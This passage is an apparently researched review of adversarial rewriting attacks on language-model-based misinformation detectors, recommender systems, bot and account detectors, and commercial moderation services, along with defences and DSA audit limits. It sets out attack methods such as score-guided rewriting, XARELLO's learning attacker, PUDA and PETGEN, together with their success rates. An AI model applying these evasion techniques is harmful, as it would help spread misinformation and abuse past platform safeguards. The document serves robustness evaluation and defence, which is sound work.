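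The TREPAT and BODEGA results also differ on whether larger models are easier to attack. In fact checking, the version of TREPAT with small edits changed 34% of the larger Gemma's verdicts and 44% of BERT's, while Gemma was the easier target for BODEGA's strongest attack. The largest models in both studies date from 2024 and are small by current standards, so the results are weak evidence of how robust a detector built on a leading model would be today.

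### How well TREPAT keeps the meaning

Two linguists compared TREPAT's successful alterations with those of the best earlier attack in 350 cases, without knowing which was which. In each case, they chose which alteration better preserved the meaning and which sounded more natural. The percentages below exclude cases where they had no preference.

| Task | Preferred TREPAT for meaning | Preferred TREPAT for naturalness |
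|---|---|---|
| Propaganda | 64% | 53% |
| Fact checking | 66% | 40% |
| Rumours | 69% | 52% |
| Hyperpartisan news | 75% | 59% |

These are preferences between two altered texts, so they don't show how often TREPAT kept the meaning well enough for the label to hold. The earlier attacks were also easy to beat in some cases, such as when one replaced the name of the *Guardian* newspaper with "forward". When both linguists made a choice on the same case, they agreed 75% of the time on meaning but only 63% on naturalness, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The naturalness results are therefore weak evidence in either direction.

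TREPAT, by contrast, sometimes repeated information, which may explain why its fact-checking texts sounded less natural. The language models also tended to replace crude or sensitive wording, which is often found in misinformation, with euphemisms that strayed from the original. GPT-5.5's refusals similarly limited the rewriting attacks in EvoHarmBench.

### Learning from earlier attempts

TREPAT starts over with each text, but someone who regularly posts misinformation can learn what gets through. *Know Thine Enemy* (Przybyła, McGill and Saggion, 2024) introduces XARELLO, which imitates such a person using reinforcement learning. It attacks the same classifier repeatedly and learns which alterations succeed. After this training, it produces better adversarial examples with fewer queries than attacks that don't learn, and its developers found it especially effective against language models.

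The practice attacks also use queries, so XARELLO makes sense only for an attacker with many texts to alter. What it learns may stop working when the operator updates the detector, so frequent retraining is a partial defence, as it is against attacks that use surrogate models.

XARELLO and TREPAT both learn from the detector's scores, which platforms rarely show. TREPAT's developers chose to rely on scores so that operators could test their own detectors with the method but outsiders would struggle to use it against a platform. *Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities In Black-box NLP Pipelines* (2026) presents an attack that does not need scores. It uses only the verdict on whether the text passed, and is limited to 10 queries. One language model rewrites the text while another uses the verdicts to revise the rewriting instructions. The targets are four systems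 that look up evidence before judging a claim, so the rewriting can affect both what they retrieve and how they classify the claim.

### Defences against rewritten misinformation

*Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems* (July 2026), a survey, lists adversarial training among the main defences, along with systems of several cooperating models, detectors of machine-written text, and training that separates what a text claims from how it is written. A detector of machine-written text could catch some of TREPAT's output, but it would also flag honest posts polished with a language model and miss misinformation reworded by hand.

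Separating content from style should help with fact checking, because a false claim stays false in any style. It is less suitable for BODEGA's hyperpartisan news task, where most of the evidence available to the detector is stylistic. For rumours, a defence by Chai and colleagues that combines rephrasing and averaging cut TREPAT's success rate by about two-thirds.

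## Can altered text mislead recommender systems and account detectors?

A recommender system ranks items for each user, so a seller who rewrites a product description is trying to raise the product's rank rather than change a label. Text-aware recommenders use titles or descriptions as well as records of what people bought or rated. Text helps most with new items, which have little purchase or rating history.

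*Adversarial Text Rewriting for Text-aware Recommender Systems* (Verma and Kumar, 2024) describes a scoring function Θ(u, i) that takes three vectors as input. The first two represent the user u and the item i, and the recommender learns them from past choices. A language model computes the third from the item's description. The score estimates the user's rating of the item or the probability that the user will choose it, and the recommender ranks items by score.

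Suppose a simple film recommender scores each film by adding a history part and a text part, where the text part is the dot product of the viewer's taste vector and the description's vector. If a viewer's taste vector is (2, 1) and the target film's plain description has the vector (0.3, 0.6), the text part is 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2. A livelier description with the vector (1.0, 0.7) raises it to 2.0 + 0.7 = 2.7.

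| Film | History part | Text part | Score | Rank before | Rank after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival A | 2.1 | 1.4 | 3.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Rival B | 1.8 | 1.3 | 3.1 | 2 | 3 |
| Rival C | 1.9 | 0.9 | 2.8 | 3 | 4 |
| Target, original description | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 4 | – |
| Target, new description | 0.6 | 2.7 | 3.3 | – | 2 |

The target has to beat its rivals' scores, which differ from viewer to viewer, so there is no fixed threshold. A smaller rise to 2.7 would have gained nothing. The same rewrite can also lower the text part of the score, which falls from 1.05 to 0.9 for a viewer with the taste vector (−0.5, 2). The seller therefore needs wording that helps with most viewers.

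A ranking also has no correct label that the attack must preserve. The closest equivalent is a requirement that the description stay true of the product. Honest sellers rewrite their descriptions too, so it is hard to distinguish an attack from advertising.

### Rewriting product descriptions

Oh and colleagues assume that a seller can edit the descriptions of their own items but not prices, images or other sellers' listings. Their attack has two variants. The first fine-tunes a small language model in two phases. In phase one, the model trains on all the descriptions in the dataset, so that it learns to write like a typical listing. Phase two continues this training but adds a penalty for low ranks:

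L_promotion = Σ_u Σ_i max( R_max(u) − Θ(u, i) + 0.01, 0 )

Here i runs over the target items, and R_max(u) is the highest score of any item for user u. For the viewer in the example, the penalty is 3.5 − 1.8 + 0.01 = 1.71 with the original description and 0.21 with the new one. It reaches zero once the target beats the previous best score by 0.01, so training concentrates on users for whom the item is not yet at the top.

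The second variant uses in-context learning, in which a language model imitates examples in its prompt without further training. Llama 2, with 7 billion parameters, receives a description and five or ten rewrites by the fine-tuned model, then writes a new version in the same style. The results are more fluent but often barely related to the product.

Phase two needs the recommender's gradients, which a platform testing its own system would have. A black-box attacker has to train a surrogate model first. Oh and colleagues assume the attacker knows the type of recommender and can create up to 5,000 fake user profiles with 50 interactions or queries each, for a total of 250,000. They count in-context learning as a black-box attack, but it is one only if the examples come from a model tuned without access to the recommender.

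The datasets cover Amazon books, Amazon electronics and films from MovieLens. Of the four recommenders, HybridMF and AMR learn users' general tastes, while UniSRec and FDSA also use the order of users' choices. Oh and colleagues rewrote a random 1% of the items, the targets. The table gives the targets' average rank for books, followed by their share of the places in users' top 20.

| Recommender | Original text | Fine-tuned, white-box | Fine-tuned, black-box | In-context learning |
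|---|---|---|---|---|
| HybridMF | 543, 10.9% | 366, 55.9% | 385, 55.2% | 536, 35.7% |
| AMR | 549, 9.1% | 497, 9.0% | 529, 8.2% | 526, 8.0% |
| UniSRec | 552, 8.8% | 395, 18.0% | 457, 14.7% | 433, 16.2% |
| FDSA | 550, 9.7% | 515, 13.0% | 540, 10.4% | 535, 10.2% |

With HybridMF, target books filled about two of a user's top 20 places before the white-box attack and eleven after it. The attack was much less effective on the other recommenders. With AMR, it raised the targets by 52 places on average but gained them no places in the top 20, so a seller would hardly benefit. On HybridMF, in-context learning improved the targets' average rank by only about six places but tripled their share of the top 20, presumably because the rewrites moved some books to the top and moved others down.

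The paper's headline result is that the white-box attack improves average rank by 5.4% to 28.5% over the best result from any other method or the original text. Compared with the original descriptions alone, the improvement is 6.5% to 32.5%.

The top-20 shares probably overstate what a seller could achieve in a real shop. The starting figures match a random ordering of about 1,100 books that includes all 100 targets, which gives the targets about 10% of the top places. In the full catalogue of 10,000 books, the same targets would start with about 1%.

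For electronics and films, Oh and colleagues published results only for HybridMF. The white-box attack raised the targets' share of top places from 7.5% to 65.5% for electronics and from 10.9% to 28.0% for films. In-context learning raised the share slightly more for electronics, to 67.2%, but only to 11.2% for films.

Some of HybridMF's weakness has little to do with the ranking penalty. On books, a model trained only in phase one raised the targets' share to 23.1%, and word swaps chosen to fool an unrelated rating classifier raised it to 19.8%. On electronics, asking GPT-4 for a rewrite without examples gave a share of 26.2%. A seller might therefore benefit under this recommender by trying several new descriptions and keeping the best.

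Oh and colleagues suggest that FDSA resisted rewriting better because it relies more on each item's own vector than on its text. AMR's resistance may come from its adversarial training against small changes to its text features. The researchers did not test either explanation. They also excluded items with few interactions, so the results don't show how well rewriting works for new products, where text matters most.

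Five people judged how realistic the rewrites were, but nobody asked them whether the rewrites were accurate. Each person saw 20 sets of three descriptions (the original, one by the fine-tuned attack model and one by GPT-2) and chose the most realistic. They chose the attack model's version 32 times and GPT-2's 9 times. If they made one choice per set, they chose the original the other 59 times.

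### Recommenders built on language models

Some newer recommenders give a language model a list of titles from a user's history and have it name the next item. The survey *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that such systems depend more heavily on item text, which gives sellers more influence. One technique it describes is adding sentences that exploit cognitive biases, such as a claim that a product is customers' most popular choice.

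*Stealthy LLM-Driven Data Poisoning Attacks Against Embedding-Based Retrieval-Augmented Recommender Systems* (2025) proposes small changes to film descriptions. In one version, a language model alters up to 10% of the text by adding emotive words. Another borrows phrases from the descriptions of related films. Either can promote an obscure film or, with unflattering words, demote a popular one.

In practice, the effect can be tiny. In *Prompt-Unknown Promotion Attacks against LLM-based Sequential Recommender Systems*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) attacked a recommender built on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. They chose five of the least popular items in each of three datasets and tried to get them into users' recommendations.

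The PUDA attack works without access to the recommender's prompt or weights. It infers a likely prompt by trial and error and trains a smaller surrogate model. GPT-4o then rewrites the target titles in the style of frequently recommended items. PUDA also adds fake users, equal to 2% of the real ones, whose histories combine the targets with popular items. Adding these users is data poisoning, because the recommender learns from their histories.

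The table gives the hit rate, which measures how often a target appears in users' top 10 or top 50. Only PUDA's row includes fake users.

| Change | Beauty products, top 10 | Beauty products, top 50 | Books, top 50 | Games, top 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0105% | 0.0317% | 0% | 0.0843% |
| TextFooler | 0.0079% | 0.0159% | 0.0587% | 0.1055% |
| DeepWordBug | 0.0199% | 0.0318% | 0.0187% | 0.1266% |
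| Added punctuation | 0.0159% | 0.0238% | 0.0657% | 0.1265% |
| BERT-Attack | 0.0119% | 0.0199% | 0.0375% | 0.0949% |
| PUDA | 0.0405% | 0.0927% | 0.0657% | 0.1635% |

PUDA nearly quadrupled the top-10 rate for beauty products. But if the rates are shares of the 40,226 users in that dataset, the number of people who saw a target rose from about 4 to 16, and the attack needed about 800 fake accounts. On books, just adding punctuation to the titles worked as well as the full PUDA attack. With numbers this small, a few users can change how the methods rank.

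These results don't show that recommenders built on language models are safer than HybridMF, because Zhao and colleagues targeted some of the items that are hardest to promote, whereas Oh and colleagues chose theirs at random from items with a reasonable number of interactions. A platform may also find it hard to object to PUDA's titles. For an eyebrow pencil, PUDA moved "waterproof" later in the title and added "long-wearing" and a size, as an ordinary seller might.

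### Adding one post to an account's history

Platforms also use models to judge whole accounts. One kind reads a user's posts in order, combines them into a single vector and classifies the user as malicious or benign. An attacker may be unable to edit old posts but can usually add a new one. He, Ahamad and Kumar (2021), in *PETGEN*, designed an attack that writes this next post. If F is the detector and p_1 to p_T are the existing posts, PETGEN looks for a post p_(T+1) such that

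F(p_1, …, p_T, p_(T+1)) ≠ F(p_1, …, p_T)

The new post also has to serve its purpose, such as praising a restaurant for pay, and fit the account, since a sudden change of style could look suspicious. PETGEN therefore starts with a summary of the user's history that gives more weight to posts on similar topics. It compares the topic of the new post with that of each old one and turns the similarities into weights with the softmax function. For example, three old reviews with similarities of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1 get weights of 0.51, 0.26 and 0.23. The summary influences every word that the text generator produces.

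Further training then pursues four goals:

- The detector should change its verdict. PETGEN uses the detector's gradients, or those of a surrogate.
- The writing style should match the user's. A second network tries to distinguish generated posts from real ones, and the generator learns to fool it.
- The post should stay on topic, such as the restaurant under review.
- It should also resemble the user's three latest posts.

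He and colleagues tested PETGEN on 3,940 Yelp reviewers and 794 Wikipedia editors, about half of them malicious. Wikipedia's administrators had identified the vandals, but the labels for fraudulent Yelp reviewers came from Yelp's algorithm, which makes mistakes. They tested PETGEN against two detectors, HRNN, which is a recurrent network, and part of TIES, a model that Facebook uses to find malicious accounts.

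The table gives white-box results. The attack rate is the share of correctly classified users whose classification changed. The last column gives this rate when the new post repeats one of the user's old posts on a similar topic. F1 scores are out of 100.

| Detector and data | F1 before | F1 after PETGEN | PETGEN's attack rate | Repeating an old post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRNN, Wikipedia | 60.1 | 47.4 | 27.0% | 21.3% |
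| HRNN, Yelp | 63.6 | 55.0 | 21.2% | 8.0% |
| TIES, Wikipedia | 61.7 | 47.8 | 24.0% | 16.3% |
| TIES, Yelp | 68.6 | 50.1 | 35.8% | 11.5% |

On Wikipedia, repeating an old edit changed almost as many of the detector's verdicts as PETGEN did. PETGEN made more difference on Yelp, where it tripled the attack rate against TIES. When it used a surrogate instead of the detector's gradients, its attack rates were between 19.7% and 33.0%.

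The detectors also performed poorly before the attack. If the F1 scores refer to the malicious class, labeling every Wikipedia editor a vandal would have scored 66.7, higher than either detector. Predictions this uncertain are easy to change, so a more accurate detector might hold up better.

The attack rate also includes benign users whose verdict changes to malicious after the new post, which doesn't help a fraudster. This may have affected the black-box test of TIES on Wikipedia, where the attack rate was higher than in the white-box test (33.0% compared with 24.0%) but F1 fell much less, to 57.8. That could happen if many of the changed verdicts were for honest editors.

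About 71% of PETGEN's Yelp posts had the same positive or negative tone as the real posts they replaced, so more than a quarter might not have served the reviewer's purpose. Two evaluators compared PETGEN's posts with those of Malcom, an earlier attack that writes fake comments. They rated 40% of the pairs equally realistic and preferred PETGEN's post in 58% of the rest. They did not compare PETGEN's posts with real ones.

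Facebook uses TIES, but He and colleagues used only the part of the model that reads sequences, without the part that uses connections between accounts, and they trained it on the Yelp and Wikipedia data. Their experiment is therefore not evidence that anyone could fool Facebook.

### Rewriting everything a bot posts

Current language models can rewrite all of an account's posts and can also act as the detector. In *Breaking and Defending LLM-Powered Social Media Bot Detection Systems*, Orenstein and Birman (2026) gave language models the profile data and tweets of 2,000 Twitter accounts, half of them bots. They then had language models rewrite the bots' tweets to sound more legitimate. The simplest method used only an instruction. The others added example tweets, guidance from a bot classifier, or advice about topic and sentiment.

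Llama 3 classified 90.8% of the accounts correctly before the rewriting and between 81.0% and 89.3% afterwards, depending on the method. Gemma's accuracy fell from 89.3% to between 57.3% and 63.8%. These figures understate the effect on bot detection because half of the accounts were human. Averaged over both detectors and all four methods, the share of bots caught fell from 92.9% to 56.1%. A third detector, Mistral, had caught only 4.5% of the bots before any attack.

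Llama's decline may not be due to the rewriting. When Orenstein and Birman repeated the test on unaltered accounts about six months later, Llama's accuracy was 84.9%, almost the same as its 84.6% average under attack. They suggest that updates to the models may be responsible. Gemma's accuracy also fell in the repeat test, to 79.5%, but was still far above its 60.5% average under attack.

Orenstein and Birman also built a defence that combines several models. Some check for signs of tampering, and others classify suspicious accounts with a warning that the text may have been altered. The combined defence reached 86.2% accuracy under attack. However, they chose its parts based on each one's performance in their earlier tests, and they tested defences against only the simplest rewriting method, so accuracy may be lower against other attacks.

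### Behaviour as protection

Rewritten tweets misled the language models in that experiment even though the models also had profile data. A model trained to combine both kinds of data may do better. Katyal (2026), in *Account-history features for social bot detection*, trained models on 2,432 Twitter accounts, 43% of them bots. One model used 12 features of the text, such as the number of links and hashtags. Another used 24 features of the account, including its age, follower counts and rate of posting, and a third used both sets.

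The measure is AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen bot gets a higher bot score than a randomly chosen human. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Features | Original tweets | Tweets rewritten | Text features replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.842 | 0.785 | 0.466 |
| Account behaviour | 0.981 | 0.981 | 0.981 |
| Both | 0.984 | 0.984 | 0.978 |

The rewriting was mild, because the program did not use a language model or look for changes that would lower the detector's score. It only reduced links, hashtags and mentions to levels typical of human tweets, and removed long runs of capitals and repeated punctuation. An attack optimised against the detector could reduce its performance by more than the fall from 0.842 to 0.785. Katyal therefore ran a harsher test that replaced the bots' text features with values drawn from human accounts, and the text-based detector then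 did slightly worse than guessing.

The behavioural detector's score stayed at 0.981 because none of its features depend on the content of the tweets, so this result doesn't test its robustness. The last row is more informative because altered text could have misled that detector. It had learned to rely mainly on behaviour, though, and its score barely fell even in the harsher test. FDSA may have resisted rewritten book descriptions for a similar reason.

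Nobody attacked the behavioural features themselves. Some are easy to change, such as the account name and whether the profile has a picture. These contribute little, since removing either the name features or the profile features leaves the AUC at 0.980. An account's age and followers are harder to fake, but a bot operator can buy an old account with followers. Katyal suggests looking for sudden changes in behaviour to detect bought accounts, but did not test this.

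The recommender, Yelp, Wikipedia and Twitter results all come from offline datasets, not running platforms. Katyal's data also dates from 2017 and 2018, and its human accounts were unusually prominent. Their average follower count, calculated on a logarithmic scale, was about 9,800, compared with about 175 for the bots. Of the human accounts, 46% had a verified badge, which X has since begun to sell. A detector trained on these accounts could mistake an ordinary newcomer with few followers for a bot.

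## What can an outside test show about a live platform?

Most of the results so far come from researchers who ran a model themselves or sent text directly to a scoring service. A platform also has thresholds, user reports, human reviewers and account records, so a model can fail without the platform failing.

### From a model to a platform

Anyone can run a downloaded model such as Detoxify as often as they like and inspect its weights. But an operator may have retrained its own copy or convert look-alike characters back to ordinary letters before scoring a post, so attacks that work on the public version may fail there. An outsider who queries a scoring service is testing the model its customers use, but each customer chooses its own threshold and decides what to do with the score. The *New York Times*, Vox Media and OpenWeb have all used one such service, Perspective, according to *Lost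 in Moderation*, and a single success rate may not apply to all three. On a platform, an outsider usually sees only whether a post stays up, and can't tell whether the result came from a model, a reviewer or another user's report.

Suppose a model catches 90% of toxic posts, and user reports and human review later catch 60% of those it misses. Then 4% of all toxic posts stay online. If an attack cuts the model's detection rate to 50%, and reports and review still catch 60% of the misses, that share rises to 20%. A test of the model alone would show misses rising from 10% to 50%, which overstates how much abuse stays online both before and after the attack.

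This calculation assumes that the later checks catch the same share of altered posts as of unaltered ones. The table shows what happens if they don't.

| What later checks catch | Toxic posts left online before the attack | After the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 60% of missed posts, altered or not | 4% | 20% |
| 60% of unaltered posts, 30% of altered ones | 4% | 35% |
| 60% of unaltered posts, 80% of altered ones | 4% | 10% |

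The second row could describe a platform that sends reviewers the highest-scoring posts first, because an altered post would be near the end of the queue. The third could describe one where odd spelling prompts readers to report a post. An outsider who has tested only the model can't tell which row describes a given platform.

The table also assumes that people alter every toxic post. If they alter only one in ten, the share left online in the first row rises from 4% to 5.6%. None of these figures includes the people who saw a post before a reviewer removed it.

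### How many texts does a test need?

Even a test of the right model gives only an estimate. The usual 95% interval for a success rate p measured on n texts is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

Shen and colleagues prepared attacks on a surrogate model, and their best result against Perspective was a 47% success rate on about 120 texts. The formula gives an interval of roughly 38% to 56%. Halving its width would take four times as many texts. If none of 120 attacks had succeeded, the true rate could have been as high as 2.5%.

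Comparisons between services are less certain still. Suppose 56 of 120 texts fool one service and 48 of a different 120 fool another. The gap is 6.7 percentage points, with a margin of error of 12.5 points. Testing both services on the same texts reduces the margin, because only the texts on which they disagree affect the gap. If 15 texts fool only the first service and 7 fool only the second, the gap is still 6.7 points and the margin falls to about 7.6, still too wide to show which service is more robust.

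These formulas assume that the results for different texts are independent. If the 120 texts came from 12 templates with ten versions each, and versions of the same template tended to succeed or fail together (with a correlation of, say, 0.3), they would carry about as much information as 32 independent texts. The interval around 47% would then run from 30% to 64%.

No formula can correct for test texts that differ from what people post. Shen and colleagues used hate speech that language models wrote from a few basic prompts, so their interval applies to other texts of that kind, not to the posts on any particular platform.

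### How the threshold changes the result

An operator can make a model look more robust without changing it. The figures in this table are invented, and the row for 0.5 matches the earlier example.

| Threshold | Toxic posts missed | Toxic posts missed under attack | Harmless posts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 5% | 25% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 10% | 50% | 8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 70% | 3% |
| 0.9 | 45% | 90% | 1% |

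Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 halves the misses under attack. If a platform receives 10,000 posts, of which 500 are toxic and altered and 9,500 are harmless, the lower threshold would catch 125 more toxic posts but wrongly flag 1,140 more harmless ones. A test that counts only misses would show a clear improvement because it leaves out the wrongly flagged posts.

Part of the improvement may also be temporary. Texts altered just enough to pass at a threshold of 0.5 may score 0.4 or 0.45, so a threshold of 0.3 would catch them. But an attacker who faces the lower threshold can keep making changes. A fairer test would set each model's threshold so that every model flags the same share of harmless posts, such as 5%, and then attack each model at its own threshold.

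Outsiders often don't know which threshold operators use, and vendors give their customers little help in choosing one. *Lost in Moderation* found that Perspective came with some guidance on thresholds, but most of the other services left the decision to the customer. Google warned in its documentation, "You should not depend on the scores for reliability or accuracy".

### An audit of both kinds of error

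*Lost in Moderation* is a 2025 audit by David Hartmann and colleagues that measures both misses and false alarms. Between March and August 2024, they sent about five million queries to commercial services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Jigsaw. Two of their datasets, Civil Comments and HateXplain, contain mostly explicit abuse alongside harmless comments. The other two, ToxiGen and the Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC), contain more implicit hate, which demeans a group without using slurs.

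The first figure in each cell is the share of toxic texts the service missed, and the second is the share of harmless texts it flagged. The researchers did not alter these texts to fool the services, so the table shows ordinary errors.

| Service | Civil Comments | HateXplain | ToxiGen | SBIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 8.1%, 7.5% | 20.0%, 44.2% | 51.9%, 7.2% | 25.1%, 12.9% |
| Google | 1.8%, 58.4% | 4.0%, 76.8% | 35.5%, 39.1% | 22.4%, 50.3% |
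| Microsoft | 28.1%, 20.4% | 10.3%, 61.2% | 63.9%, 16.4% | 42.0%, 32.0% |
| OpenAI | 25.6%, 17.1% | 8.9%, 41.1% | 33.2%, 5.6% | 53.4%, 9.0% |
| Perspective | 20.9%, 3.3% | 20.6%, 42.3% | 75.4%, 1.2% | 55.0%, 21.8% |

The 33.2% miss rate reported for OpenAI on ToxiGen is probably wrong, because its published accuracy and F1 score both imply that it missed about 54% of the toxic texts. With that correction, Google's service missed the fewest toxic texts on all four datasets. It also flagged more harmless texts than any other service on all four.

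On Civil Comments, a test that counted only misses would therefore rank Google well ahead of Amazon. But at these error rates, if 500 of 10,000 comments were toxic, Google would miss 9 toxic comments and wrongly flag about 5,550 harmless ones, while Amazon would miss about 40 and wrongly flag about 710.

Perspective had the opposite problem on ToxiGen, where it missed three-quarters of the toxic texts and flagged almost no harmless ones. Its accuracy was 61.6%, but its AUC, which doesn't depend on the threshold, was 82.9%. The researchers suggest that gaps like this may come from the threshold. AUC is normally somewhat higher than the best possible accuracy, but if the scores for toxic and harmless texts followed bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 82.9% would still allow an accuracy of about 75%. A lower threshold would therefore probably have helped.

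Perspective's AUC was much higher on Civil Comments, at 97.2%. Jigsaw published that dataset and reports similar scores for Perspective in its own documentation. The results on the other three datasets are probably a better guide to how the service handles unfamiliar text.

### Errors that fall on particular groups

Overall error rates can hide much worse results for some groups. ToxiGen's test texts about Jewish people included 200 toxic and 200 harmless ones. Google's service labelled 385 of these 400 texts as toxic, so it must have flagged at least 185 harmless ones. Services also tended to miss hate speech against disabled people, and Microsoft's in particular missed hate speech against Asian and Latino people.

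A new threshold would not solve Google's problem, because no single threshold can separate harmless texts about one group from toxic texts about others when a service gives the harmless texts higher scores. The researchers calculated an AUC for each group on a mixture of texts about that group and texts from the whole dataset. Random scores would give an AUC of 50%, and Google's was 49% for Jewish people and 41% for disabled people.

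The researchers tested whether the names of groups caused such errors by swapping the names in otherwise identical sentences, for example replacing a minority group with the corresponding majority. The bias was strongest for "gay", which raised scores by an average of 0.24. An increase of that size would raise a harmless sentence's score from 0.35 to 0.59, past a threshold of 0.5. OpenAI's service seemed the least biased in this test.

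Becker and colleagues found a related problem when they set each detector's threshold to maximise its overall F1 score. All but one of the detectors then flagged many harmless texts about gay people. The original study's results did not show this pattern, which Becker and colleagues attribute to the new thresholds. The size of the effect is unclear because they report that Perspective flagged 595 texts about gay people, correctly or incorrectly, which is more than either of their collections could contain for one group.

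For *Lost in Moderation*, two researchers also read 928 of the services' false alarms and 1,086 of their misses. They attributed between 19% and 28% of each service's misses to implicit hate, but no more than 3% to unusual spelling. However, deliberate misspelling usually fooled Perspective and OpenAI's service when Shen and colleagues tried it, so the low share for unusual spelling doesn't mean that the services can withstand it.

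The readers also thought that 7% to 12% of the supposed misses were not hateful, so some of the errors are in the datasets' labels rather than the services' decisions.

### Reporting a weakness and testing again

Researchers who find a weakness in a commercial service can report it to the vendor. OpenAI acknowledged Shen and colleagues' findings, as Jigsaw did, but the later test of Perspective shows that vendors don't always fix the weaknesses they acknowledge. A vendor can also train its model on the reported texts without making it better at recognising new alterations, so a retest should include new examples as well as the old ones.

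Publishing the altered texts lets other researchers check a result, but it also gives people ready-made ways to evade the service. Becker and colleagues put their code and data in an archive where readers have to request access.

Models can also change without notice. Becker and colleagues tested a dated version of OpenAI's model, so others can repeat the test for as long as OpenAI offers that version. Customers who ask for the latest version may get a different model. The researchers couldn't tell whether Jigsaw had updated Perspective's model since the original study.

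Testers can check whether a model changed during a test by sending the service the same set of ordinary and altered texts at the beginning and end. If the scores change, the model probably has too. The set needs altered texts because an update could change the scores on those alone. *Lost in Moderation* reports consistent results from a repeat of its main experiments in June and July 2024, about three months after the first run. A major update between the two runs is therefore unlikely, but the results are not evidence of how the services behave in 2026.

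### What European law allows outsiders to see

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives outsiders some rights to information about the largest platforms. Its strictest rules cover platforms and search engines that at least 10% of the EU's population visit each month (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). The European Commission added Reddit, Roblox and ChatGPT to the list of covered services in August 2026. Companies on the list must assess and reduce the risks their services and algorithms create, such as the spread of illegal content. They must also undergo independent audits and give researchers access to data. Companies that break the rules can be fined up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover.

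These rules don't cover every model that outsiders want to test. According to *Lost in Moderation*, Google has to give researchers data about its largest services, but Jigsaw has no such duty for Perspective.

*What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026) explains that Article 40 of the DSA gives researchers two routes to data. Since 2023, platforms have had to give eligible researchers data that is already public on their sites. Since October 2025, researchers who meet further conditions have also been able to apply through national regulators for non-public data.

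Researchers cannot calculate either of a platform's error rates from public data alone. If a sample of 10,000 visible posts contains 40 toxic ones, the platform may have removed another 10 toxic posts from the same period or another 960. Its miss rate would be 80% in the first case and 4% in the second. To count false alarms, researchers would need to read the posts the platform removed, which generally means using the route for non-public data.

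That route has started slowly. Most of the largest platforms have their EU base in Ireland, so many applications go to the Irish regulator. When the law firm Matheson published *Article 40(4) Of The Digital Services Act* in 2026, the regulator had not yet ordered any platform to provide data and had reportedly rejected one application.

Even public data has been hard to get. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers. It found that X had accepted only 4.7% of their requests, according to *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data* (Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering, 2026). In February 2026 a Berlin court ordered X to give one research organisation access to public data, and confirmed that researchers can sue for it in their own countries. In July the Commission accepted X's proposed remedies. *X's Data Access Remedies Are a Win for Researchers*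 (Samuel, 2026) reports that X must offer free access through its data interface, state in its terms that eligible researchers may collect public data automatically, and improve how it vets applications.

None of these commitments permits researchers to post altered abuse to see whether it stays up. Such a test could break a platform's terms and would expose users to the abuse. An auditor could avoid both problems by running altered copies of old posts through the platform's model without publishing them. The DSA requires platforms to give auditors access to all relevant data.

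### Have auditors tested robustness?

The published reviews of DSA audits describe no test of this kind. Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, reviewed most of the 19 reports that platforms published in late 2024. He lists trying to evade a platform's measures among the more advanced methods auditors could have used, but he found limited checks that the reports described only in general terms. For example, the accounting firm EY inspected one notice submitted to Facebook and confirmed that the sender had received a receipt.

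EY's audit of YouTube was more relevant. The auditors concluded that YouTube had properly assessed how deliberate manipulation of the service affects its risks, but they relied on the reasoning in YouTube's own risk assessment. EY stated that it gave no opinion on the design, operation or monitoring of YouTube's algorithms. KPMG and Deloitte included similar statements in their audits. The rules require auditors to test algorithms only if they have "reasonable doubts" about compliance, but they may do more.

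Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, reviewed what all 19 audit reports concluded about the duties to assess and reduce risks. He found that auditors had mostly checked procedures and documents. Auditors gave no conclusion on these duties for four platforms, including Facebook and TikTok, because the Commission was already investigating them. X's auditor, FTI Consulting, was the only one to reach negative conclusions, and X replaced it for the next round.

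Albert looked only briefly at the second round of reports, which platforms published in November 2025, so those reports could include a robustness test that he missed. KPMG (2026), which audits platforms itself, says audit results are steadily improving but content moderation remains a difficult area. Better results could reflect better documentation, and they are not evidence that a platform's models have become harder to fool.
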